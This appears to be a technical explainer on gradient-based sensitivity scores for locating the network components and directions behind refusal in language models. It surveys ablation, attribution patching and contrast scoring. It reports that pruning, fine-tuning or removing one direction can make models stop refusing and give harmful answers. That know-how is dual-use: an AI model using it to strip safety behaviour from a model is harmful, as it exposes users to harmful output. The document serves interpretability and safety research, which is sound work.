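# First-order sensitivity scores for locating the components behind a trained behaviour

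## Locating a trained behaviour in a network

A first-order sensitivity score uses a gradient to estimate how much a number measured on a neural network would change if someone removed one part of the network. The number may be the network's training loss or a measure of a single behaviour, such as a language model's tendency to decline harmful requests. In pruning, engineers use the scores to choose which parts to delete to make a network smaller and reduce the computation it needs. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by its internal computations, and they use the scores to find the parts that produce a behaviour. Both fields use the scores because removing each part and measuring the change, though more reliable, would take too long.

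### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which the layers then revise one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier layers have added. The Llama-type model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

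Each layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention heads and then from a feed-forward block, or MLP. The attention heads work in parallel, each moving information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP multiplies the stream by a weight matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second weight matrix to get back a vector of the stream's size. The outputs of the non-linear function are the neurons. According to Elhage and colleagues, each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so a network with 32 layers and 4,096 dimensions would have about half a million neurons.

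After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. That prediction depends only on the final stream at the last position, which is the only position with access to the whole prompt.

A weight is a number that training has fixed, so it is the same for every prompt. An activation is the value that a neuron, head or layer takes on a particular prompt. Either can be the unit of study, and "component" below means any part that one can score or remove: a single weight, a row of a weight matrix, a neuron, an attention head, or the output of a whole layer.

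Every head and feed-forward block adds its output to the same stream, so the logits split into a sum with one term per component. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how to read each component's direct contribution from that sum. But a head in layer 5 may add almost nothing to the logits directly and still supply information that a neuron in layer 20 depends on. Measuring that indirect effect as well requires changing the head and recomputing everything that comes after it.

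Which components carry a behaviour is a causal question. To answer it, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in the Google DeepMind paper *AtP*, require a list of components, a set of prompts on which the behaviour occurs (each with a reference prompt for comparison), and a metric, meaning a single number that represents the behaviour. The list determines how finely the behaviour can be located. There are a few dozen candidates if the components are whole layers, and hundreds of thousands if they are neurons. The search also relies on the hope that a small part of the network is responsible for most of the behaviour. Kramár and colleagues point to several case studies in which this was true.

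### Why anyone wants refusal located

Refusal of harmful requests is a good test case because developers deliberately train models to do it, using known methods. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual ones as supervised instruction tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, constitutional AI, and optimisation on preference data. However, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) notes that pretrained Qwen models already show refusals before alignment training, so that training may not account for all of the behaviour.

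Refusal is also not always easy to recognise, because a model can withhold information without apologising. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) instructed its human evaluators to count any response that withheld the requested information as a refusal, including answers that looked helpful but offered only surface-level advice.

One reason to look for the components behind refusal is to explain the behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* examines which parameters carry the behaviour in an aligned model relative to its unaligned counterpart, and notes that this direct question about weights has received less attention than it might. Another reason is to monitor refusal. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked internal measures of refusal while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was fine-tuned on only ten synthetic harmful examples. The model's activations within the refusal-related subspace weakened, the subspace drifted,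 and attacks succeeded more often. This result covers one model under deliberately harmful training, and the internal measures changed together with the behaviour, so it remains unclear whether they would give early warning during milder fine-tuning.

The most practical reason to locate a trained behaviour is to predict damage. Pruning can unintentionally make a model much less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) studied small language models with some of their layers removed, and found that the share of unsafe prompts refused fell in every model family, from 66–97% before pruning to 29–51% after. The paper counted refusals by matching phrases, a method that agreed with human labels on 92% of 240 responses, so the drop is too large to be a counting error. Retraining afterwards did not fully solve the problem. The unpruned Qwen model had refused 97% of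 unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mix with safety examples restored both the refusal of unsafe prompts and the excessive refusal of harmless ones. After retraining on a mix without safety examples, the model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones.

Further training can do similar harm. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes how refusal can collapse after fine-tuning on data with no harmful content and no examples of refusal, and attributes this to the disruption of a routing mechanism that implements the behaviour. Toxicity filters are little help because, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) points out, the samples that do the damage contain nothing for such a filter to catch. *DataShield* (2026) instead screens training samples with directions in the model's own activations, one for harmfulness and one for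 compliance. This method uses directions rather than a list of components, but it rests on the same assumption that knowing what refusal depends on inside the network makes it possible to predict what a change will break.

### Removing a component and measuring the effect

Ablation is the direct way to find out whether a component matters. The experimenter replaces the component's value with a reference value, runs the model again on the same prompt, and notes how far the metric has moved. The ablation effect is this difference:

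ablation effect = M(component at its reference value) − M(component intact)

Here M is the metric. The simplest reference value is zero, though researchers also use the component's mean or its value on a different prompt. The choice can affect the result.

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) use about the simplest way to silence part of a network. A linear layer computes y = Wx + b, where W is a weight matrix and b is a vector of constants. To silence output i, they set row i of W and entry i of b to zero. They change nothing else and do not retrain the network, so any change in behaviour must come from silencing that output. They measure refusal with a margin that compares the logits of tokens that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") with those of tokens that open a compliant answer ("Sure").

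Suppose that margin is 3.0 on a harmful request and falls to 2.2 when the experimenter sets one neuron to zero. The ablation effect is −0.8, which means the neuron was supporting refusal on that prompt. A positive effect would mean it was working against refusal. Removing components that work against refusal makes a model refuse more, and Eswar and colleagues use this method to install refusal in models that had too little of it.

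### The cost of doing this for every component

Each ablation needs its own run of the model, known as a forward pass. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) states that a full sweep over n prompts and k components takes on the order of n × k forward passes. This is manageable for attention heads. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, so a sweep over a hundred prompts takes 102,400 forward passes.

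Testing every component separately becomes impractical when the components are small. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model, for a 1,024-token prompt, treating a neuron at each token position as a separate component. At a thousand runs per second, an optimistic rate for a model of that size, testing them all on one prompt would take a month. The same problem arises with single weights, since measuring the importance of M parameters exactly means evaluating M versions of the network, each with one parameter missing, as Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues (2019) observe in *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning*.

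Gradients avoid this problem. The gradient of the metric with respect to an activation is the rate at which the metric changes as that activation changes. Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training nearly all neural networks, computes gradients by the chain rule, working from the output back to the input. It uses the gradient at each layer to compute the gradient at the layer before, so a single backward pass gives the gradient for every activation and every weight in the network.

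The number of passes then no longer depends on the number of components, so it is the same for heads as for neurons. On one prompt, one forward pass and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of removing each component. If the reference values come from a second prompt, collecting them takes one more forward pass. Kramár and colleagues give this total of two forward passes and one backward pass for all components on a pair of prompts. For the hundred prompts above, a few hundred passes replace the 102,400.

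### The first-order estimate

A gradient describes how the metric responds to a tiny change in a component, whereas ablation makes a large change. Taylor's theorem relates the gradient to the effect of that large change.

Let a be the component's activation on a given prompt, and write M(a) for the metric as a function of that activation, with the prompt and the weights fixed and all later layers recomputed. Now shift the activation by an amount δ. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write out the expansion:

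M(a + δ) = M(a) + g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the gradient at a, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation moves. The first-order estimate keeps the gradient term and drops everything after it:

M(a + δ) − M(a) ≈ g · δ

Removing a component sets its activation to zero, so δ = −a and the predicted effect is −g · a. If the activation is a vector, such as the output of an attention head, the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. For a single weight w, the same reasoning gives −g · w. Molchanov and colleagues square this product of gradient and weight because they care about the size of the effect, not its sign. Computing it takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the gradient.

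Suppose the neuron from before has an activation of 2, and the gradient of the refusal margin with respect to that activation is 0.5. The predicted change from ablating the neuron is 0.5 × (−2) = −1.0, which would lower the margin from 3.0 to 2.0. The actual ablation lowered it to 2.2, a change of −0.8. The estimate's error is therefore 0.2, the true effect minus the predicted one.

Such an error can arise because the slope is 0.5 at the neuron's actual activation but may change as the activation is reduced to zero. If the slope fell steadily to 0.3, its average would be 0.4, and 0.4 × (−2) gives the observed −0.8. The dropped Hessian term accounts for exactly this change in slope. Taylor's theorem guarantees a small error only when δ is small enough, and setting a component to zero makes δ as large as the component's own value.

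Whether an error of 0.2 matters depends on how the estimate is used. The estimate had the right sign and roughly the right size, which is enough to put this neuron on a shortlist, but the error could still change a ranking. A second neuron with an estimate of −0.9 and a true effect of −0.9 would rank below the first despite having a larger true effect. Kramár and colleagues allow for such errors by sorting all components by the estimate, then running real ablations from the top of the list down and discarding the false positives. This procedure can still miss a component whose estimate is wrongly close to zero, because it may never be checked.

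### One component and many

One can always check the estimate for a single component by ablating that component and comparing the result. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. On image classifiers trained on ImageNet, Molchanov and colleagues found a rank correlation above 93% between their scores and a reliable estimate of the true importance. In language models the errors can be large but unevenly spread. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) traced 80% of the total error on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to only four components.

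The separate effects of components may not add up to their effect as a group, even when each is measured exactly. If someone ablated every neuron in a model one at a time, the summed effects of ten neurons could still be far from the effect of removing all ten together, for instance because some of them can substitute for one another. Molchanov and colleagues state that they assume parameters are independent when they score them individually. In the Taylor expansion, this assumption amounts to ignoring the Hessian terms that link one component to another. Zhang and Wang point out that these terms matter as soon as an experimenter changes several components at once.

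A result from vision-language models, which take images as well as text, suggests how much a search for the components behind a behaviour can miss. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used activation patching, a form of ablation that runs the model instead of relying on a linear estimate, to identify heads and feed-forward layers as influential for refusal. In a model pruned to 50% sparsity, the rate of genuine refusals was 32.5% after 30 supposedly safety-critical components were removed and 32.6% after random components were removed. The heavily pruned model was also giving many incoherent answers, which makes the comparison harder to interpret, but a faulty gradient estimate cannot explain the similar rates.

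## Choosing the number that stands for the behaviour

A first-order estimate needs a metric that changes smoothly when a component changes. The share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, which is the obvious measure of refusal, does not change smoothly. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) computed this share by having each model write up to 512 tokens, always taking the most probable next token. They then searched each response for twelve phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and scored it 1 if it contained at least one of them and 0 otherwise.

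With greedy decoding, a tiny change in a weight shifts every logit a little but rarely changes which token has the highest one. When the top token stays the same, so do the text and the score, and the gradient is zero. At the few points where the top token changes, the score can jump from 0 to 1, and the gradient does not exist. Averaging over many prompts makes the steps smaller but does not remove them. Using a language model as judge has the same problem, because its score also depends on the finished text. If the model samples its tokens at random, the expected refusal rate becomes smooth, but estimating its gradient takes many generated responses per prompt. Researchers therefore differentiate a substitute and use the refusal rate to check the results.

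### The loss on a refusing response

One substitute comes straight from training. Take a harmful prompt and a response that declines it, and compute the negative log-likelihood of the response:

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of the response, and the sum runs over every token in the response. The loss is low when the model assigns the refusal a high probability, so removing a component that supports refusal should raise the loss. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this loss with refusals that Llama-2-7B-chat had generated itself.

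Most of that sum has little to do with deciding to refuse. Each term is conditioned on the preceding tokens, so after the first few words the loss measures how well the model continues a refusal that has already begun. Suppose ablating one component cuts the probability of the opening words from 0.9 to 0.3 and changes nothing afterwards. The loss rises by log(0.9/0.3), about 1.1. Ablating a second component, which helps with English grammar, adds 0.05 at each of 40 tokens, or 2.0 in total. The grammar component ranks higher, although the decision to refuse depends on the first.

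Scoring only the opening words reduces the problem, since the grammar component adds just 0.15 over three tokens. Wei and colleagues got similar results whether they used full responses or only the segment announcing the judgement, such as "I am sorry". However, they also subtracted components important to general text in that comparison, and this may already have dealt with the grammar problem.

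A very short target can be a weak measure of a behaviour, even when it is common in examples of that behaviour. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) measures refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by the log-probability of "I can't", a phrase that accounts for about 88% of the refusals in a set of 11,000 labelled responses. The measure's AUROC, the chance that a refused prompt scores higher than an answered one, was only 0.764, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

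*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) scores neurons without choosing a target response. It multiplies a neuron's activation by the size of the weights that carry it onwards, which takes only a forward pass. This product measures how much the neuron passes on, but not whether that pushes the model towards refusing or complying, so only the choice of prompts can make the score specific to refusal.

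### The margin between opening tokens

A refusal margin, like the one in the earlier ablation example, needs only the logits at the last prompt position, which predict the first token of the answer. Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, define it as

G(x) = log Σ_{t in R} exp(zₜ) − log Σ_{t in C} exp(zₜ)

where zₜ is the logit of token t, R holds openers such as "I", "Sorry" and "Unfortunately", and C holds openers such as "Sure", "Here" and "Certainly". The softmax divides every exponential by the same total, so G equals the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of opening with a token from R over the probability of opening with one from C. It takes one forward pass and no generated text.

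Other versions combine the logits differently. Eswar and colleagues describe margins between the largest logits in each set and between the two means, while Arditi and colleagues compare the refusal tokens with the rest of the vocabulary. The choice affects the gradient. Suppose R has two tokens with logits 5 and 1. The maximum is 5, the mean is 3, and the log-sum-exp in Foo and Lee's formula is 5.02. If the second logit falls to −3, the maximum stays at 5 and the log-sum-exp falls to 5.00, but the mean drops to 1, even though the probability that the model opens with a refusal barely changes. With the mean, a component that affects only improbable tokens can therefore look important.

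The token lists can also mislead, because "I" begins both "I can't" and "I'd be happy to". Foo and Lee found this overlap harmless on Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that accepts speech, because all 300 refusals opened with "I'm" and none of the 180 compliant answers began with "I". The overlap may matter on other models. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) tests whether a layer might write strongly towards any set of tokens. It compares the layers' push towards the refusal set with their push towards 16 control vocabularies of the same size, half of them matched to the original tokens by the length of their unembedding vectors. A ratio near one would mean that the layers did not favour the refusal tokens over the controls.

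To test how well the margin tracks what the model goes on to write, Foo and Lee compared the sign of G with labels for complete responses from Qwen2.5-Omni. The two agreed on 81% of 180 responses, and on 97% of those with a margin larger than 3 in either direction. Agreement was only 70% on responses written after an ablation, where margins lay near zero, so the proxy was least reliable for ablation experiments.

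A large change in the margin may also leave the text unchanged. In four audio models, removing a direction from one layer lowered the margin by between 5.6 and 7.7. This turned 75% of refusals into harmful answers in one model, 49% in another, 10% in a third and none in the last. Ultravox, the model with 10%, started with an average margin of 13.1, so the margin could easily still favour refusal after a drop of 7.7. Foo and Lee offer this only as a possible explanation, since the baselines came from separate runs.

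### Projection onto a direction

The last common substitute ignores output tokens and reads the residual stream inside the network:

P(x) = r · h(x)

Here h(x) is the residual stream at a chosen layer and position, usually at or near the end of the prompt, and r is a unit vector that points from compliance towards refusal. Arditi and colleagues report that removing one such direction stops many chat models from refusing. They obtain r by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. *EmoRSS* (2026) instead trains a classifier to separate activations that precede a refusal from those that precede a compliant answer.

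Projecting the residual stream at a chosen layer onto the refusal direction requires no word list. The projection also divides into one contribution per component, because the residual stream is the sum of the components' outputs. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) projects each component's output difference between harmful and harmless prompts onto the refusal direction, and finds that some components contribute negatively. The projection cannot score components after the chosen layer, because they do not affect it and their gradients are zero.

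The larger difficulty is knowing what r represents. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-Omni, the direction that Foo and Lee fitted separated harmful from benign prompts almost perfectly, but removing it there changed the refusal margin by only −0.10, compared with −7.10 at layer 16. A projection at layer 8 would therefore have been a poor guide to what refusal depends on.

A direction fitted to harmful and harmless prompts may represent harmfulness rather than refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) extracted a direction for each and constructed a task on which pushing activations along the two directions had opposite effects. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, which puts them close to a right angle. EmoRSS partly protects against this confusion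 by fitting r to what the model did rather than to what the prompt asked for.

### Components that any fluent text needs

A component that scores high on refusals matters when the model refuses, but it may matter just as much when the model explains a recipe. To write a refusal, the model has to parse the prompt, keep track of word order and produce grammatical sentences. The components that do this will score high on almost any text, especially when the score is computed from the loss on a whole response.

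When Wei and colleagues removed the weights with the highest uncorrected scores on refusals, Llama-2-7B-chat stopped refusing, but its average accuracy on six ordinary benchmarks also fell from 0.58 to about 0.35. Damaging a model's general ability to write also damages its ability to refuse, so the lost refusals do not show that those weights were specific to refusal.

### Scoring by contrast

The usual remedy is to measure something else as well and look for components that score high only on refusals. The first step is to pair every harmful request with a benign one on the same subject, so that components that handle the subject should score about equally on both. Foo and Lee, for example, pair a request to write malware with a question about how incident responders contain it.

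Prompts matched on subject can still differ in other ways. Foo and Lee's benign prompts came from templates, while the harmful ones were ordinary commands. When they refitted the layer-16 direction with naturally written benign prompts, the effect of removing it shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Much of the original effect may have come from how the prompts were phrased.

With scores from two sets of text, the simplest contrast is subtraction. Suppose three components have these scores:

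| Component | Refusals | General text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The raw ranking on refusals puts A first. Ranking by the difference puts B first and A last, behind C, which hardly affects refusal.

Subtraction requires the two scores to share a scale, which they may not if one comes from a refusal margin and the other from a next-token loss. Set difference avoids this requirement by using only ranks. Wei and colleagues take the top q% of weights in each matrix row by their score on refusals, then remove every weight that is also in the top p% on general text. *How Fragile Is On-Device Language Model Safety?* (2026) still uses the same operation, with a score that multiplies each weight by the size of its input.

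A drawback is that the result depends on two cut-offs. In the example, taking the top two components on refusals and removing the top one on general text leaves B. Removing the top two on general text leaves nothing, because B ranks second there even though it scores only 0.05. Wei and colleagues searched over values of p and q from 0.1 to 90 to find combinations that worked.

A penalty offers a gradual version of the same idea:

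S = score on refusals − λ × score on general text

With λ = 0.5, A still leads B by 0.475 to 0.375. Above λ = 0.625, B leads. Eswar and colleagues combine a penalty with matched prompts. They score how strongly each row promotes compliance, because they remove rows that work against refusal. They convert the scores to percentile ranks within each layer and subtract each row's rank on benign prompts from its rank on harmful ones. From that difference, they subtract λ times the row's rank for predicting ordinary Wikipedia text. They tried six values of λ and kept the one that produced the most refusals of harmful prompts within limits on benign refusals and on damage to general text prediction.

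*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns the separation instead, looking for the part of the weight change between a base model and its fine-tuned version that accounts for refusal but not general ability.

### What the contrast removes

All of these methods would discard component A at some setting, and that could be a mistake. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* that a model has to understand that a request is harmful before it can refuse it. If A contributes to that understanding, refusal and many other tasks depend on it. A component that only handles grammar could have the same scores, 0.90 and 0.85, and the subtraction would not distinguish it from A.

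Real models share components in this way, though the amount varies with the method. *LED-Merging* (2025) reports substantial overlap between the top 20% of neurons for safety and the top 20% for general usefulness in most layers of Llama-3-8B models. *NeuronTune* (2025) found between 64 and 104 shared neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, depending on the cut-off. The number rose as the lists grew, but longer lists overlap more even by chance, so the rise is weak evidence of sharing.

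Li and colleagues ran several selection methods on ten sets of harmful prompts and divided the number of components selected every time by the number selected at least once. For the gradient-times-weight score on Llama-2-7B-chat, this overlap was 0.29, and it fell to 0.18 after they removed the components important to general text. For a method that selects whole rows or columns of weight matrices, it fell from 0.62 to 0.16 on the same model. Low values are unsurprising because a component must be selected on all ten sets to count towards the overlap. The drop, however, means that the contrast with general text removed components that had been selected more consistently than the ones that remained.

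Whether that matters depends on the purpose. B is the better choice for changing refusal while leaving everything else alone. A list used to predict whether pruning will break refusal needs to include A as well, because losing A would break refusal along with much else.

### The wording and the decision

Another weakness of the margin, which contrast does not fix, is that it measures only how a refusal begins. Arditi and colleagues use the single token "I" as the refusal set for Llama 3. In one of their examples, a modified Llama 3 model is asked for proof that the Earth is flat. It replies "I'm happy to help!" and then explains that the Earth is round. The answer begins with the refusal token, but it contains no refusal phrase and gives the user nothing harmful. In another example, the model opens with a refusal and then supplies what the user asked for.

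Even labels for complete responses differ on such cases. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) counts any response in which the assistant says it cannot or will not help, even if it then helps. It does not count a silent change of subject, which the evaluators for *Refuse without Refusal* would have counted. Eswar and colleagues acknowledge a related risk that a model could satisfy both their margin and their refusal classifier merely by learning to begin like a refusal, because both respond to opening phrases.

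If the chosen number is the logit of a word such as "I" or "Sorry", the scores may locate only the components that write that word at the end of the network. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) differentiated the logit of a refusal token in a multilingual model and found nearly all of the net effect in layer 18, where the feed-forward part scored +9.5 and attention scored −8.9. Scores in all other layers were near zero. The paper interprets layer 18 as where the model writes a decision it made earlier. Because these scores include indirect effects, the earlier layers could in principle have scored highly, but here they did not.

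Arditi and colleagues guard against the same problem by rejecting candidate directions from the last fifth of the layers. A direction that late may do little more than produce the word "I", so removing it could suppress the word without affecting the decision.

A fall in any of these measures also does not show which step failed. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) notes that a model may stop refusing because it no longer represents a request as harmful, or because it still does but no longer acts on that representation. More or better safety data would address the first failure, but the second requires repairing the link between recognising harm and refusing.

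## Computing a first-order score

With a differentiable metric M chosen, one formula covers the whole family of first-order scores. Take any number v inside the network, such as a weight or an activation. Let v₀ be its current value and v_ref the value that an ablation would give it. The estimated ablation effect is

score = (v_ref − v₀) · ∂M/∂v

with the gradient taken at v₀. The published scores differ in the choice of v and v_ref, and in how they combine the results from many prompts or many weights into one number. Several of them are the same quantity under different names.

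### Gates on neurons and heads

An early version dates from 1988, when Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, looked for a cheap way to tell which units a small network could do without. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. To avoid measuring this unit by unit, they multiplied each unit's output by an imaginary gate α, where 1 leaves the unit as it is and 0 removes it, and used the slope at 1:

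E(α = 0) − E(α = 1) ≈ −∂E/∂α, at α = 1

The gate always stays at 1, so nothing in the network changes. It is only a device for taking the derivative.

In one example, a network had four inputs and needed only the first to answer perfectly. Removing that input raised the error by 5.36, but the gate estimate of the increase was 0.46, too small by a factor of more than ten. It still identified the right input, because the estimates for the other three were between −0.03 and 0.01.

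For a single neuron with activation a, the gate α passes αa to the rest of the network. The chain rule then gives ∂M/∂α = a · ∂M/∂a at α = 1, which is the familiar activation × gradient.

*Structured Pruning for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (He and Xiao, 2023) describes a 2016 method that applied this product to image networks. For each feature map (the grid of outputs from one filter), the method multiplied each activation by its gradient, averaged the products, and took the absolute value.

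An attention head can have a gate too. The gate's gradient is then the dot product of the head's output with its gradient, added up over all token positions. Michel, Levy and Neubig scored heads with such gates in their 2019 paper *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*

### Gates on single weights

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) puts a gate on every individual weight. By the same chain rule, the gate's gradient is w · ∂L/∂w, a step that *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) writes out. The factor w is essential because removing a weight means shrinking it by 100%. The gate's gradient measures the effect of shrinking each weight by the same small fraction, whereas the plain gradient ∂L/∂w measures the effect of changing each weight by the same small amount.

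Lee and colleagues designed their score for pruning a network before any training, using a single batch of about a hundred examples. They took the absolute value to keep any connection with a large influence on the loss, in either direction, so that training could use it. This reason does not apply to a trained model, where a weight that supports refusal and a weight that works against it can have the same absolute score, although removing them has opposite effects. Mozer and Smolensky kept the sign and removed the unit with the lowest relevance, which could be a unit that was increasing the error.

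A weight score also has no token position, because the model uses the same weight at every position and backpropagation adds up the gradients from all of them. An activation has a separate score at each position, so its scores can show that a neuron matters only at the last token of the prompt.

### Replacing a value instead of removing it

Zero is a drastic reference value. It removes everything a component does, including what it does on every prompt alike. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, uses the component's activation on a contrasting prompt instead:

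score = (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

Here a is the activation on the original prompt, a′ is the activation on the contrasting one, and the gradient comes from the original run. Suppose the neuron from the earlier example, with activation 2 and gradient 0.5, has an activation of 1.5 on a matched harmless request. Its score for removal is −1.0, but its score for patching is −0.25. If its activation were 2 on both prompts, the patching score would be zero, however much the refusal depended on it. Patching therefore finds components that respond to the difference between the two prompts.

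In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a particular later component. They ranked the edges by the absolute value of the score and kept the top ones as the circuit, the subnetwork responsible for a task.

### Undoing training in one place

None of these reference values has anything to do with training. For a behaviour that fine-tuning put into a model, a natural choice is the value that each weight had before:

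score = (w_before − w_after) · ∂M/∂w

The gradient comes from the fine-tuned model, and the score estimates how M would change if we restored one weight to its value before fine-tuning and kept the other fine-tuned weights. Adding the scores of all the weights in a head or neuron estimates the effect of restoring the whole component.

The ranking can differ greatly from the ranking for removal. Take two weights that both have a gradient of 2 with respect to the refusal margin:

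| Weight | Before | After | Score for removal | Score for undoing training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.80 | −1.60 | −0.04 |
| B | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.20 | −0.40 |

Refusal depends far more on A than on B, but fine-tuning hardly changed A. B is small, and fine-tuning reversed its sign. A search for what the model needs to refuse should therefore find A, while a search for what safety training changed should find B.

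In this form the score is a derivation from the general formula. The closest published method is the mirror image of it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, start from the base model and insert weights from its fine-tuned counterpart, so their gradient comes from the base model:

score = mean over prompts of [ Σ (w_after − w_before) · ∂F/∂w ] / G

The sum runs over the weights of one head or neuron. F measures how closely the residual stream at a chosen layer matches a direction for instruction following, and G is the difference in F between the two models on that prompt. A score of 1 would mean that one component's weights were enough to close the whole gap. Sun and colleagues use this estimate to screen neurons, which are too numerous to test one by one. They actually insert the weights when they study heads or check the top candidates.

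If M were a linear function of the weights, inserting and restoring would have effects of the same size with opposite signs, but in real networks the sizes can differ. Suppose fine-tuning made one component detect harmful requests and another turn that detection into a refusal. Restoring either one in the fine-tuned model would stop the refusals, but inserting either one alone into the base model would have no effect.

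Two other methods use parts of the same idea. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) actually swaps pretrained and fine-tuned weights, component by component, to find where a model retrieves facts it learned in fine-tuning. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* uses the first-order estimate but sums it over the entire model, giving one number per training sample that estimates how far fine-tuning has changed the loss on that sample. Splitting the sum by component would give each component a location score.

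The sum of the undo scores over all weights estimates the effect of reverting the whole model, and this estimate can be checked against the true value from one forward pass through the earlier model. A large mismatch means that curvature or interactions matter somewhere, although it does not show where. The same check is not useful for removal scores, because their sum estimates the effect of setting every weight to zero, which is not of interest.

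Its main limitation is that it requires the weights from before fine-tuning, which developers do not always publish. It also assigns no importance to anything that pretraining set up and fine-tuning did not change. Pretrained Qwen models already refuse some requests, so the score would probably miss part of their refusal mechanism.

All the forms so far fit in one table. The passes are per prompt and cover every component at once.

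| What changes | From | To | Estimated effect | Passes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate on a neuron or head | 1 | 0 | −∂M/∂α | 1 forward, 1 backward | Mozer and Smolensky |
| Activation | a | 0 | −a · ∂M/∂a | 1 forward, 1 backward | 2016 method in He and Xiao |
| Single weight | w | 0 | −w · ∂M/∂w | 1 forward, 1 backward | Lee and colleagues |
| Activation | a | a′ | (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a | 2 forward, 1 backward | Syed and colleagues, after Nanda |
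| Single weight | w_after | w_before | (w_before − w_after) · ∂M/∂w | 1 forward, 1 backward | Derivation; reverse form in Sun and colleagues |

### Why the gradient of a trained loss can vanish

Training changes a network's weights until the average loss stops falling. At a minimum of this loss, the gradient is zero for every weight, and so is weight × gradient. Every weight would then be scored as useless.

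In 1990 Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, accepted this and left the first-order term out. They began with the full expansion for a change δ in the weights:

change in loss = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ_{i≠j} hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ + higher-order terms

The first sum is zero at a minimum. They dropped the third because it needs the whole Hessian, which had about 6.5 million entries even for their network of 2,600 weights, and they assumed that the higher-order terms were small. Setting a weight w to zero means δ = −w, so only this remains:

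saliency = ½ h w²

Here h is the curvature of the loss along that one weight. A weight of 0.5 with a curvature of 4 has a saliency of 0.5. A backward pass much like the usual one computes every h with roughly as much compute as the gradient needs.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The sum of the saliencies predicted the rise in the loss well until they had deleted about 800 weights, or 30% of the total. With retraining, they could delete about 60% of the weights and keep almost the same performance.

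Molchanov and colleagues object to one of the assumptions. At a true minimum no curvature is negative, so removing a weight can never lower the loss. They point out that large networks do not settle so neatly, and that some neurons do lower the loss when removed. Their own solution keeps the first derivative but squares it before averaging:

score = mean of (g · w)²

Squaring the gradients before averaging prevents positive and negative values on different examples from cancelling. When the mean of g · w is zero, its mean square is its variance across examples. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the mean square also corresponds to a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predicted probabilities are to each parameter.

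The squared score is close to the saliency used in Optimal Brain Damage. By a standard result in statistics, the average squared gradient of a negative log-likelihood equals its average curvature if the labels come from the model's own predictions. The mean of (g · w)² is then about h w², which is twice the saliency and ranks the weights identically. The squared score therefore captures curvature using only first derivatives. The statistical result does not apply to a refusal margin, which is not a log-likelihood.

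It is hard to say in general how badly cancellation affects refusal. Training minimises the average loss over all the training data, so the mean gradient over refusals alone need not be zero. The refusal margin is not usually a training objective, so there is no reason to expect its mean gradient to be zero.

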